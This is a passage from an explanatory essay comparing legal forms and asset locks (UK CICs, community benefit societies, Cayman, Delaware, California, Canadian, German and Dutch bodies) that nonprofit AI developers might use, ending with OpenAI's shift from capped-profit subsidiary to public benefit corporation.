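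Co-op News' *MPs discuss demutualisation threat to LV=* reports that the MP Gareth Thomas told Parliament that LV='s chairman had admitted the sale would have been impossible without the 2019 change of legal form. About 89,000 votes were enough to approve that change, roughly a fifth of the number that a transfer under article 14.23 would have needed. The founders of a nonprofit developer would therefore be wise to make changing its legal form at least as hard as changing the distribution bar.

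Money may help explain why LV='s members voted so differently from the RAC's. Each RAC member received more than £30,000, while LV= offered its members £100 each. Two votes on different businesses prove little, but they suggest that a 75% rule works better when members have little to gain. The members of a successful AI developer could have far more to gain than the RAC's did.

### Whether founders should bind their successors

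Entrenchment gives founders power over successors who may know more than they did. An AI developer's founders might entrench a duty to publish every model because they fear that a few companies will control the technology. Ten years later, its researchers might find that a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If a single member blocked an amendment to remove the duty, the directors would have to break the articles or publish the dangerous model.

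Sometimes the people whose votes are needed cannot be found. Before its conversion, LV= had about 2.2 million members on its books and could not trace about 1.16 million of them. Its actuaries estimated that only 224,000 of the missing members might still be alive. A 50% turnout rule that counted everyone on the books would have required 1.1 million voters, but LV= could reach only about 1.04 million, so no proposal could have passed.

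Founders can avoid much of this trouble by entrenching very little. A duty to publish every model depends on predictions about how the technology will develop, while a ban on paying profits to insiders depends on them much less. The *Blue Paper* from the Dons Trust, the supporters' trust behind the football club AFC Wimbledon, took a selective approach and proposed a "Super" category of restricted decisions to give the stadium extra protection. LV='s turnout rule was also selective, since it applied to transfers to non-mutuals and left room for a merger with another mutual.

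Wrongly removing a distribution bar is also harder to correct than wrongly keeping it, because members can remove the bar the next year but are unlikely to return money they have already shared out. This argument is weaker if the bar prevents a developer from raising the capital it needs, because a laboratory that runs out of money may not recover.

LV='s chief executive gave a similar warning that the company had to give up mutual status to survive. Its members refused, and merger talks with another mutual, Royal London, later failed. The attempted sale cost £33 million, according to The Independent's *Insurer LV= reveals £33m failed deal costs while boss handed £511,000 bonus*, or £43 million, according to Co-op News' *After LV= escapes demutualisation*. LV= is still a mutual, and its members can vote on its resolutions, according to its *AGM and membership questions*. The warning has so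 far been wrong about LV=, but it might be right about an AI developer, which has to keep buying computing power to stay competitive and has no income from policies sold decades ago.

Hunt and Willetts also question whether successors have a right to the money. They think a mutual's current members hold its reserves for future members as well as themselves. On that view, entrenchment only takes away a power that no generation should have had. LV='s board, by contrast, thought it unfair to make today's savers finance a future that many of them would not share. Hunt and Willetts's view seems more convincing for a donor-funded developer, since its members may have promised no more than £1 each.

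Section 22 also limits entrenchment by letting members correct a mistake if they all agree. But a veto holder who disagrees can block the correction, even if everyone else recognises the mistake. Founders could make the entrenchment lapse after, say, 15 years unless the members renew it, but a patient bidder would then know how long to wait.

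## Locks set by statute and held by an outside body

Section 22 lets Tarn AI's three founders delete any clause they wrote themselves if they all agree, but not a clause that Parliament requires. For some legal forms, British law requires an asset lock, a rule that keeps assets in use for the stated purpose and that even a unanimous vote cannot remove. A public authority is responsible for enforcing the lock.

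### The community interest company

Parliament created the community interest company (CIC) in 2004 for businesses that want to serve a community without becoming charities. A CIC is a limited company, with or without shares, that accepts some extra rules. According to the official notes to the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004*, the Regulator of Community Interest Companies decides which companies qualify. The test is whether a reasonable person might think the company's activities benefit the community, which can mean the whole population or a section of it. An AI developer that published safety research would probably pass. A CIC cannot also be a charity, so neither it nor its donors get a charity's tax reliefs.

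Once it has paid its debts, a CIC must keep its assets for its community purposes. The government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* lists four kinds of transfer that it may make:

- a transfer at full market value, so that money replaces the asset;
- a transfer to an asset-locked body named in its articles, such as a charity or another CIC;
- a transfer to an asset-locked body that the articles do not name, if the Regulator consents;
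- a transfer for the benefit of the community.

If Tarn were a CIC, its founders could still sell the business to the technology company for £90 million. But the money would belong to Tarn, and the founders could not pay it to themselves or close the company and share it out. Tarn could also give its model to a university that was a charity, provided the articles named the university or the Regulator agreed.

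The guidance is inconsistent about when a CIC needs consent. One passage requires it for every transfer below full value, while others exempt a transfer to a body named in the articles. A CIC that plans to give away something valuable would be wise to ask for consent first. It must also disclose the transfer in its annual community interest report, which anyone can read on the companies register.

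A community interest company (CIC) can pay dividends only if it has shares. Its articles can allow dividends only to asset-locked bodies, or to private investors as well. Dividends to private investors may not exceed 35% of the company's profits, and the rest must stay in the business or go to the community. A CIC that pays dividends to private investors is not a nonprofit in the strict sense.

Investors cannot avoid the cap by selling their shares back to the company at a gain, because the company may pay no more than the shares' paid-up value. If the company closes, they get back their original capital and any unpaid dividends. They also cannot avoid a cap by calling their investment a loan, because interest that varies with a CIC's performance has its own cap, which rose to 20% in October 2014. A statutory lock protects a company from its own members, but the government can loosen it,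 and no CIC's members had to approve the 2014 increase.

### Ways out of CIC status

According to the guidance, a community interest company (CIC) can never become an ordinary company and can only dissolve or become a charity. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) document *Conversion from a community interest company* describes a third option, conversion into a community benefit society that has a statutory asset lock. Community benefit societies are trading bodies with members, and they have their own statute and register with the FCA. To convert, the CIC's members pass a special resolution, the CIC Regulator decides whether the company may leave, and the FCA registers the new society.

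The FCA is right, and the guidance is incomplete. The 2004 Act originally prohibited this conversion because societies had no statutory lock at the time, so a CIC's members could have escaped its lock by converting it into a society. The Act let ministers lift the prohibition once societies had an equivalent lock. The additional conversion route doesn't help anyone trying to get at the money, since it leads to another locked form.

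Few CICs convert to another form. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 120 conversions in the year to March 2025, out of 37,081 companies. Its text describes these as ordinary companies becoming CICs, but its table describes them as CICs becoming something else. The table is probably correct, because the growth it reports for the previous year adds up only if conversions count as departures.

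Dissolution is far more common, with 3,832 CICs dissolved in the same year. Any assets left after the debts are paid go to the body named in the articles or, if they name none, to a recipient the Regulator agrees to. If the registrar strikes a CIC off the register before anyone has dealt with its assets, they pass to the Crown as ownerless property. The Regulator can then ask a court to restore the company so that the assets can be recovered for the community.

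### The Matrix.org Foundation

The Matrix.org Foundation, a CIC, looks after Matrix, an open standard that lets people on different messaging services talk to each other. In *Introducing the Matrix.org Foundation* (2018), the project promised "an immutable asset lock" that would stop anyone from ever selling or transferring the Foundation's intellectual property. The statutory lock is looser, because it would let the Foundation sell that property to a software company at full market value, as long as the Foundation kept the money for its purposes.

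The difference matters when an asset is valuable because of who controls it. If a safety-minded AI developer sold its most capable model to a careless competitor for a fair price, its finances would be intact, but the sale might defeat its purpose. To rule out a sale altogether, founders would have to add their own clause to the articles. This would be an ordinary entrenched clause, which the members could remove if they all agreed.

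The announcement also promised an immutable "mission lock" and quoted article 4 of the Foundation's first articles, whose objects include empowering users to control their communication data. "Immutable" is again rather strong, because when Parliament passed the 2004 Act, the government intended CICs to be able to change their objects with the Regulator's approval, after making reasonable efforts to notify the people affected. In practice, the Foundation's conduct depends heavily on its Guardians. The project wanted them to be people the wider community trusted, who would keep one another honest.

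### The charitable company

In England and Wales, a charitable company limited by guarantee needs the Charity Commission's consent to become a community interest company, a change that involves amending its name and articles. If the company converts without consent, the Commission can ask the High Court to quash the conversion. Even if the Commission consents, section 39 of the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* keeps the company's existing assets tied to its original charitable purposes.

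Suppose Oakmere AI is a charity with £10 million. It becomes a CIC and broadens its purpose from safety research to supplying useful AI to the public. The £10 million must still go to safety research, but money that Oakmere earns later can pay for its new activities. This restriction makes a change of purpose unattractive to anyone who wants a charity's existing wealth. It gives less protection to a young AI developer, which may hold very little when it converts and earn nearly all its money afterwards.

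A charity's purposes can also become obsolete. A donor might give Oakmere £5 million to test a kind of AI system that everyone has abandoned ten years later. Under cy-près (from Norman French, roughly "as near as possible"), charitable assets can be redirected to a similar purpose. The £5 million might then go towards testing newer systems, but the failure of the original purpose would not entitle Oakmere's members to the money. Cy-près therefore reduces the problem of founders binding their successors.

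The Charity Commission does intervene. In September 2026 it opened an inquiry into Cumbria Community Homes, which houses vulnerable adults and appeared to have no functioning board of trustees. According to the Commission's *Regulator investigates housing charity and restricts transactions*, the charity may not dispose of property without the Commission's consent in the meantime. But intervention can come late. The same month, the Commission opened an inquiry into Crossfields Institute, an educational charity that had not filed accounts for three years. Civil Society's *Regulator investigates education charity with three sets of accounts overdue* (2026) reports a concern that the charity's activities may already have moved to a non-charitable company. Neither inquiry has concluded.

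### The community benefit society

The FCA requires every community benefit society to have rules against distributing profits or assets to its members. But Co-operatives UK's *Asset lock provisions* explains that a society can amend a lock it wrote for itself, with the FCA's approval. Regulations made in 2006 let most non-charitable societies adopt a stricter, statutory lock by special resolution, using prescribed wording. A society that adopts this lock cannot later alter or remove it.

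The FCA can issue warnings and enforcement notices to a society that breaks the statutory lock, and can order its officers to compensate for the loss. If the society closes, members get back the share capital they put in, and any remaining assets must go to another locked body.

A locked society can still become a community interest company (CIC). Wrigleys' *Converting a community benefit society into a community interest company* (2022) sets out the procedure. At least half of the members have to vote at a first meeting, and 75% of those voting have to agree. A second meeting, between 14 days and a month later, has to confirm the decision by a simple majority. LV='s 15% turnout would have fallen far short of the turnout required at the first meeting. The law requires wide support even for a move from one locked form to another, perhaps because members may care about their legal form for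 reasons besides money.

Because the statutory lock is permanent, a society that has it cannot later amend its rules and apply to become a charitable society, as it could with a lock of its own making. According to Wrigleys, it generally has to set up a new charitable body and merge with it. The lock therefore obstructs a move to stricter rules as well as to looser ones. Founders who expect to want charitable status eventually might do better to apply for it at the outset.

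### What the locks leave open

All these locks restrict where assets may go. They say much less about whether the people in charge are any good.

A community interest company (CIC) may pay its directors a salary, but the guidance requires it to be reasonable and transparent. Paying directors more than they are worth to the company and its community may breach the asset lock. The annual report must disclose directors' pay, but the government's list of its minimum contents does not mention other employees' pay. A CIC developer could therefore pay its senior engineers several million pounds each without disclosing it in the report.

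Assets can also leave through ordinary trading. *Asset-locked body* (2019), by the Regulator's staff at the Community Interest Company Office, stresses that a CIC must honour its contracts, even if a failed venture forces it to sell assets to pay its debts. If Oakmere were a CIC and committed itself to £30 million of computing power that it turned out not to need, it would still owe the supplier the money and might have to sell its models to pay. The supplier would end up with much of Oakmere's wealth without anyone having broken the lock. A sale at market price is also lawful, although the price of an AI model is easy to dispute.

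Weak directors are harder still to deal with. The Regulator can remove a CIC's directors or appoint new ones, but only on specified grounds, such as mismanagement or a failure to serve the community. Directors who always defer to a large commercial partner may give the Regulator no such grounds, because they can still file their accounts on time, draw modest salaries and sincerely trust the partner's judgment.

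They can also change strategy. A developer that began by testing other companies' models for dangers might decide to build a chatbot instead. A reasonable person might think that either activity benefits the community, so the company could keep its CIC status. Founders can limit such changes, because the 2004 Act lets a CIC either adopt broad commercial objects or confine itself to specific activities that benefit the community. If it confines itself and then stops carrying out those activities, the Regulator has grounds to step in. Specific objects therefore make an outside lock considerably stronger, but they also mean the company needs approval for changes that may be sensible.

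### How actively the Regulator enforces the lock

On paper, the CIC Regulator can demand documents from a CIC, order an audit, sue directors on the company's behalf, appoint a manager, freeze assets and ask a court to wind the company up. An Official Property Holder on the Regulator's staff can take charge of a CIC's property to protect it.

In the year to March 2025, the Regulator received 36 complaints and opened no formal investigations. Two were about directors' pay, five about financial mismanagement and none about transfers of assets. The Official Property Holder took over no property. Preston (2026) points out in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* that earlier years were similar. The Regulator's report for 2022–23 described the absence of investigations as "a fantastic achievement".

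Preston thinks this quiet record is more likely to mean that few people know the Regulator exists than that CICs rarely misbehave. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025, twice as many as the CIC Regulator had received in its own reporting year. All 73 concerned fundraising, and the CIC Regulator had recorded no complaints under that heading. These figures support Preston's explanation, but they are weak evidence about breaches of the asset lock, which outsiders would struggle to spot anyway.

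The office is also very small. The Regulator and nine colleagues, all part-time, spent £380,212 in 2024–25, or about £10 for each CIC. The Charity Commission's budget of £37.9 million is roughly £220 for each charity. Part of the difference is deliberate, since the 2004 Act requires the Regulator to supervise no more than is necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. The public also arguably has less at stake in CICs, because they don't get charities' tax reliefs. But most CICs are small local enterprises, such as repair cafés and swimming groups, for which light supervision can be enough. The same office might be badly outmatched by an AI developer with hundreds of millions of pounds and its own lawyers.

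The office may soon stop being a separate body. In May 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government intended to integrate the Regulator's functions fully into Companies House, the company registry (answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament, *Companies House*, 2025). The minister expected no direct savings. Andy King, the chief executive of Companies House, also became CIC Regulator in February 2026. He may use the powers more readily than previous regulators did, but he must also run a register of more than five million businesses.

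## Equivalent forms in other countries

Only companies registered in the UK can use the community interest company's asset lock, and most nonprofit AI developers are elsewhere. Founders in Seattle, Montréal or Berlin have to choose among other forms, whose names don't reliably indicate how they work. How well each form would resist people who want a developer's money or control of it depends largely on what stops it from paying profits to insiders, whether it can convert into another kind of organisation, who can amend its constitution, and who supervises it.

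### Guarantee companies abroad and the Cayman foundation company

Ireland, Australia and Hong Kong also have guarantee companies, and India's section 8 company serves a similar purpose. The rules on paying out profits depend on the local statute and the company's own articles, so they can differ even among guarantee companies.

In the Cayman Islands, the form can differ greatly from the British one. A company there can register as a foundation company, which may be limited by guarantee and may continue without members. DIMO's *Articles of Association* show how one such company works. DIMO is a blockchain project whose digital token lets holders vote on some of the project's affairs.

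A company without members needs someone else to oversee the directors, so DIMO must have at least one supervisor at all times. The supervisor can inspect the accounts, demand reports from the directors and vote at general meetings alongside any members. If the post falls vacant, the directors must fill it, and if they fail to, the company secretary must apply to a court. But the directors choose the supervisor and can dismiss them, including for objecting to the directors' plans. The directors can also reduce the supervisor's powers in the terms of appointment, or waive a conflict of interest.

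The directors hold most of the other powers too. They can amend nearly all of the articles without asking the members. They set their own pay, and a director may vote on a contract between the company and the director's own firm after disclosing the interest. Winding up the company requires the directors' approval and a notice from the supervisor, but the directors decide where any surplus goes. A second constitutional document, the memorandum, can restrict these powers. The articles don't ban paying insiders, so any such ban would have to be in the memorandum.

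Suppose Tarn AI, the fictional developer with three founders, were a Cayman company with these articles and an equally permissive memorandum. The founders are its directors, and there are no members to consult. They accept the £90 million offer for the business, but the supervisor refuses to sign the winding-up notice. Within a day, they can dismiss the supervisor, appoint a friend and decide where the money goes. They would still have a duty to act in the interests of the company and its objects, but they owe that duty only to the company, which they themselves run.

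DIMO gives one outside group, the Council, more protection. The Council acts by a vote of the token holders, and the directors cannot amend the articles to remove its powers unless it agrees. It can dismiss directors, but only after the directors have adopted bylaws. This arrangement is a problem for a nonprofit developer because tokens can be sold, so a bidder could buy votes, which is impossible in a guarantee company. A developer that chose the Cayman form would do better to have a university or a charity appoint the supervisor, and to bar the directors from amending that rule.

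### Delaware and California

The American ban on distributing profits covers employees as well as founders, directors, officers and members, according to DMLP, a legal guide for online publishers. The dividend ban that Oakmere AI copied from a British charity covers only members. In practice, the American ban leaves much the same gap, because a nonprofit may still pay reasonable salaries.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Like a British guarantee company, a Delaware nonstock corporation (one without shares) is not automatically a nonprofit. It can give its members a right to part of the profits, so founders who want a nonprofit have to leave that right out.

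In Delaware, a nonprofit's directors often elect their own successors, and they can amend the charter, the corporation's founding document, by a simple majority unless the charter requires the members' approval. On a board of seven, four votes are enough. In a British guarantee company whose seven trustees were its only members, the same change would take six votes if everyone took part, because it requires a 75% majority. Founders in Delaware can make their charter harder to amend, but they need to do it while they still control the board.

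California protects charitable property more directly. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, is a California corporation, and the Mozilla blog Lizard Wrangler explains that its property is "irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes". A later board cannot release that property for private use, even unanimously. The phrase refers to charity in general, so how firmly the property is tied to work on the web depends on the foundation's stated purposes and any conditions donors attached to their gifts.

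A charitable corporation in California must also notify the attorney general before it transfers all or substantially all of its assets outside the ordinary course of its activities. This is weaker than requiring consent, because a court has to decide if the attorney general objects and the directors persist. But the attorney general at least learns of the deal while it can still be stopped.

One nonprofit can answer to officials in two states, as OpenAI's does, because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California.

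### Canada's federal not-for-profit corporation

Canadian law gives members a larger role. Mondaq's *US Non-Profits Expanding to Canada* compares the members of a federal not-for-profit corporation to shareholders, since they elect and remove the directors and vote on certain fundamental changes. The article is written for American nonprofits that want to keep control of a Canadian offshoot, which they can do through membership. These voting rights let a broad membership discipline the board, but they would also let a foreign parent appoint the board if it were the only member.

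A federal corporation has no share capital. According to a government *Briefing Book* on an earlier version of the legislation, it may not distribute income or assets to its members unless the statute permits the payment or the payment furthers the corporation's activities. The second exception is useful when members are universities or charities. If Oakmere were a Canadian corporation with a university among its members, it could pay the university to test its models. But a member could also rely on this exception to seek payment for a service that less clearly furthers the corporation's activities.

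Under the *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act* (2009), registered charities and "soliciting corporations" that close must give any remaining property to qualified donees, a tax-law category made up mostly of charities. A soliciting corporation is, roughly, one that receives more than a set amount in donations and other public support. Other corporations distribute their remaining property according to their own articles.

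Suppose Oakmere closes with C$7 million left after paying its debts. If it was funded by donations, all of the money must go to a qualified donee. If it was funded by subscriptions, its five members can take C$1.4 million each, provided its articles allow this. Founders can prevent such a payout with a winding-up clause like the one in Oakmere's British articles, but a donor cannot assume that the articles contain one.

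The Act also applies the same rule to a corporation that received enough donations during a set earlier period, so a developer cannot avoid the rule and keep the money by stopping fundraising shortly before it closes. Donors can protect themselves by giving property on condition that the corporation return it on dissolution, in which case the liquidator must give it back. A government that paid for a developer's computers could use such a condition to recover them.

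Hilborn Charity eNews' *Are you now or have you ever been a soliciting corporation?* sets out the extra duties that soliciting corporations have while they operate. They need at least three directors, two of whom must not be officers or employees. A public accountant must review their financial statements, and they must send a copy to Corporations Canada, the federal registry. The rule on outside directors would be valuable in an AI developer, whose staff may have more to gain than anyone else from a change of course. But a board of nine could meet the rule with only two outside directors, and the other seven could outvote them.

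It is unclear whether any of this applies to LawZero. Founders in Montréal can incorporate under federal or Québec law, and LawZero's *Website Privacy Notice* (2025) does not specify which it used. The notice allows for LawZero to sell or transfer its assets, or merge with another organisation. This wording is common in privacy notices, so it is not evidence of a plan, but a nonprofit can sell what it owns. The Canadian and German governments are funding LawZero, so their taxpayers have reason to want to know which statute governs it and where its assets would go if it closed.

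### Germany's nonprofit company and the plan for locked assets

A German nonprofit can be a *gemeinnützige GmbH* (gGmbH), an ordinary limited company whose articles commit its profits and assets to public-benefit purposes. Unlike most guarantee companies, it has shareholders. The commitment is a condition of tax relief, and the tax office checks that the company honours it. Shareholders can vote to drop the commitment if they accept losing the relief and perhaps owing back taxes. taz's *Neue Unternehmensform* describes the same weakness in asset locks that other German companies write for themselves, which the owners can remove by resolution.

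Some companies guard against this by giving a foundation a "golden share", which lets it veto such changes. *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus et al., 2026), a motion by the Greens in the German parliament, calls these arrangements expensive and legally uncertain. The governing parties had already agreed to create a simpler alternative, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or company with locked assets. Germany's justice and finance ministries set out their proposal in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

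A GmgV would have to keep all its profits. Its members could not sell their membership or leave it to their heirs, and on leaving they would get back at most what they had put in. If the company closed, it would pay its creditors and former members, and anything left would go to another GmgV or to the state. This is stricter than the community interest company's asset lock, which allows some dividends. The ministries would also forbid payments that rise with profits, including bonuses for the executive board and returns on loans that depend on how well the company does.

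With the ban, the ministries hope to stop anyone's interest in the profits from influencing the company's decisions. If Oakmere borrows €20 million, a lender who charges 6% interest receives €1.2 million a year whether Oakmere's profit is €10 million or €50 million. A lender entitled to 30% of the profit would receive €3 million in the first case and €15 million in the second, and so would have a strong reason to press for an early product launch. The ministries would also limit pay to normal levels, but they mention this limit only for board members and consultants, so a senior engineer might still negotiate a very high fixed salary.

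Members could not remove the lock even if they all agreed, and a GmgV could not convert into any other German form. The ministries want to allow a move to another EU country only if the company takes a form there with a comparable lock. This restriction has to comply with EU rules on restricting conversions; otherwise, members who wanted the money might be able to escape the lock by moving the company abroad.

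The ministries are considering whether to let founders write other permanent clauses, for instance on the company's line of business or on whether it may ever sell that business. British company law has no equivalent, because members can remove such clauses if they all agree. Members of a GmgV would be unable to remove them, even if a clause proved to be a mistake, such as an ill-judged duty to publish every model.

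Members of a GmgV would normally have one vote each, although a founder who brought in an existing business could keep extra votes or a veto. The ministries would rely on the auditing associations that already examine German cooperatives to supervise these companies, so no new regulator would be needed. An association would check a new company's articles, then audit its compliance with the lock every one or two years, depending on the company's size. The ministries have not settled how to supervise companies between audits.

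The most practical objection is to the ban on profit-sharing finance. Beck and colleagues support the permanent lock but would let a GmgV offer lenders a share of its profits without votes. They think separating votes from profits protects the company well enough. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 gives reason to doubt this, because employees with a stake in future profits helped reverse the nonprofit board's decision even though they had no vote on the board. But Beck and colleagues are right that young companies need flexible finance. A developer that could offer neither shares nor part of its profits would have to rely on donations, ordinary loans and its own earnings, and few lenders would finance an unproven AI model at a normal rate of interest.

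Taxes would slow growth further. The ministries propose no tax privileges for the GmgV, and taz puts the resulting burden at about 30% of profits. Oakmere would keep about €7 million of a €10 million profit. The company would also owe a substitute for inheritance tax every 30 years, because its wealth would never pass through anyone's estate. Beck and colleagues object that nobody inherits anything from a GmgV, so there is no gain to tax.

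Other critics object that the lock is permanent. In *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), the German bar association warns that this could misallocate capital and make it harder for a business to reach its "best owner". The objection is serious for family firms, which are among the most likely users, because the bidder who offers the most for a machine-tool maker, for example, may well have the best plans for it. It is less persuasive for a nonprofit AI developer, whose founders may have chosen the form because they feared what the highest bidder would do.

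A GmgV might not have to serve the public. The ministries are considering whether to require a sustainable or public-interest purpose, which Beck and colleagues oppose. Without that requirement, a company that designed chatbots to be addictive could protect its assets as securely as a safety laboratory could. It would be a nonprofit in the sense that nobody could take the profits, but this would give customers no reason to think better of its products.

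The GmgV does not exist yet. When the ministers presented the plan, the rest of the government had not agreed to it, according to dpa-AFX's *SPD-Minister schlagen neue Form von Unternehmen vor*. The Greens were still asking for a bill in July 2026. In November, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release presenting the succession adviser Thorsten Luber's criticism, still described the form as planned. The cooperatives bill that the government sent parliament in October is a separate reform, covering matters such as digital meetings and faster registration, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Regierung plant Modernisierung des Genossenschaftsrechts* (2026). For now, a German developer has to use an existing form, as LAION did when it registered as an association.

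### The Dutch foundation

A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, has no members, so nobody can take it over by buying out members or by joining and outvoting them. According to its *Governance* page, Lawyers for Lawyers is one such foundation and depends on money and help in kind, mainly from lawyers, law firms and professional associations. These supporters can stop giving if they dislike what the board does, but giving does not entitle them to a vote.

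Under Dutch law, a foundation's purpose cannot include paying its founders or directors, and payments to other people must have an idealistic or social aim. The board can amend the articles only if the articles allow it, and otherwise has to go to court. Converting the foundation into a company also requires a court's permission. After a conversion, the foundation's existing assets stay tied to their old purpose unless a court releases them. This restriction resembles the British rule for a charity that becomes a community interest company.

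A public prosecutor or another interested party can ask a court to dismiss a foundation's directors for serious failings. This differs sharply from DIMO because directors cannot dismiss a judge who disagrees with them. But courts act only when somebody brings a case. If a developer's board slowly became too friendly with a commercial partner, there would be no members to complain, and a prosecutor might never hear of it.

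### The forms side by side

The table includes two British forms for comparison. Its Cayman entry describes DIMO's arrangements, which other foundation companies need not copy.

| Form | What bars distribution | Conversion or closure | Who can amend the constitution | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British guarantee company, if not a charity or CIC | Its own articles | Members can remove the limits | Members, normally with 75% of votes | No dedicated regulator |
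| British community interest company | Statute, with capped dividends if it has shares | Only into another locked form or a charity | Members, within statutory limits | CIC Regulator |
| Cayman foundation company (DIMO) | Nothing in the articles, though the memorandum may | Directors decide where the surplus goes | Directors, but the Council can protect its own powers | A supervisor whom the directors can dismiss |
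| Delaware nonprofit nonstock corporation | Its charter and, if exempt, tax law | Attorney general can challenge misuse of charitable assets | Usually the board | Attorney general |
| California charitable corporation | State law and the dedication to charity | Existing assets stay charitable | The board, with any voting members | Attorney general, who gets notice of major transfers |
| Canadian federal not-for-profit corporation | Statute | Donation-funded bodies must leave assets to qualified donees | Members vote on fundamental changes | Corporations Canada receives accounts from soliciting corporations |
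| German gGmbH | Articles that meet the conditions of tax law | Shareholders can give up charitable status, at a tax cost | Shareholders | Tax office |
| German GmgV (proposed) | Permanent statutory lock | No other German form | Members, except for the lock | Cooperative auditing association |
| Dutch foundation | Statute | Conversion needs a court's permission | The board if the articles allow it, otherwise a court | Courts, when somebody brings a case |

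Voting members can remove a board that stops pursuing its purpose. But the members may themselves want the money, as those of the RAC did, or the board can admit new members until its opponents are in a minority. A nonprofit without members avoids both risks but leaves its directors answerable to nobody inside the organisation. Its protection then depends on the founding document and on whether the supervisor is independent of the directors and has time to pay attention. A Dutch court is independent but may never receive a complaint, while DIMO's supervisor is close enough to notice a problem but can lose the job for raising it.

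Germany's proposed form would partly escape this trade-off, because its members could vote on most things but no majority could give them the assets. Anyone who captured the membership would control the company but have no direct way to take its money. That would remove most of the incentive to capture a furniture business, but an AI developer's models may be worth controlling even for someone who never receives a dividend.

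## Nonprofits that control a for-profit company

A nonprofit that needs more money than it can raise from donations and loans can set up a company, sell shares in it, and try to keep control. A museum that owns the company running its gift shop usually owns all of it, but an AI developer that sells shares has to share ownership with investors, who expect a return and often want a say in how the business earns it.

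### Separating votes from money

A share normally gives its holder part of the profits and a vote on who sits on the board. A company can separate these rights by issuing different classes of shares. Suppose a fictional nonprofit, Oakmere AI, needs £2 billion for computers. It moves its models and staff into a new company, Oakmere Trading, and sells investors 70% of the ordinary shares, which pay dividends but carry no vote for directors. Oakmere AI keeps the other 30%, along with a special share that lets it appoint the whole board.

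If Oakmere Trading pays a dividend of £100 million, the investors receive £70 million and Oakmere receives £30 million. Oakmere's articles still stop it from passing its £30 million on to its members, but they don't restrict the investors' £70 million. In return for giving up that share, Oakmere has its computers and still chooses the people who decide how to use them.

Choosing the directors may not be enough to control the company. They may owe duties to the investors as well as to Oakmere's purpose. They could also issue new voting shares, or sell the models and leave Oakmere in control of a company without its main assets, so Oakmere needs a veto over both. Oakmere also owns 30% of the business and gains financially as it grows, which gives Oakmere some of an investor's reasons to hurry a product to market.

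### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any further profit on it would go to the nonprofit.

A cap this high would make no difference to most businesses. It mattered because OpenAI might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A company that owned such a system might become richer than any in history, and the cap reserved most of that wealth for the public.

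The nonprofit also had unusually full control. It owned the management company that ran the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's directors could manage the business directly, without a second board. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, quoted this clause when it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the mission. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI, which OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded.

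The nonprofit did much less once the subsidiary existed. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf warned that tax filings are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission, since its products might or might not serve that mission. But by the time its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the nonprofit was very small compared with the company it controlled.

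### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business on its own. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and make grants for health care, education and science. Press reports the following month valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

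OpenAI also planned to remove the profit cap. It explained in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. But if competition keeps profits down, nobody reaches the cap and it costs investors nothing. They gain from its removal mainly if profits become enormous, which is the situation OpenAI created the cap for. OpenAI could fairly reply that a complicated structure puts investors off anyway, and that it needed their money to compete at all.

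That same month, OpenAI dropped the other half of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It did not define "control", and Not For Private Gain replied that the right to elect directors would be worth much less than the power to manage the business. The group's main objection was that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their successors would have the same duty and face the same facts, and might feel bound to make the same choice.

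### What a public benefit corporation has to do

A public benefit corporation can sell shares, list on a stock exchange and pay dividends of any size. Its directors must consider shareholders' returns, the public benefit named in its charter and the people materially affected by the company's conduct. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

Suppose a developer's safety team wants three more months to test a model, and the delay would cost $500 million in sales. The directors could cite the public benefit to justify waiting or the shareholders' interests to justify refusing, and a court would struggle to fault either decision if they had considered it properly. The legal form therefore protects a board that wants to be careful, but does little to stop a board from taking risks.

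Outsiders can do little about a careless board either. Only shareholders with a significant stake can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit, and they stand to gain if the company favours profit. According to Not For Private Gain, there were no known reported cases of such a suit in more than a decade.

Shareholders can also vote to end a company's public benefit status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds majority, but since 2020 the board can propose the change and holders of a simple majority of the voting shares can approve it, unless the charter sets a stricter test. xAI gave up its benefit status under a similar law in Nevada. How hard it is to convert a public benefit corporation depends on its charter and its controlling shareholders, so a nonprofit parent needs its own veto.

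### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which changed the ownership of its business. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI made several commitments, which the California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit.

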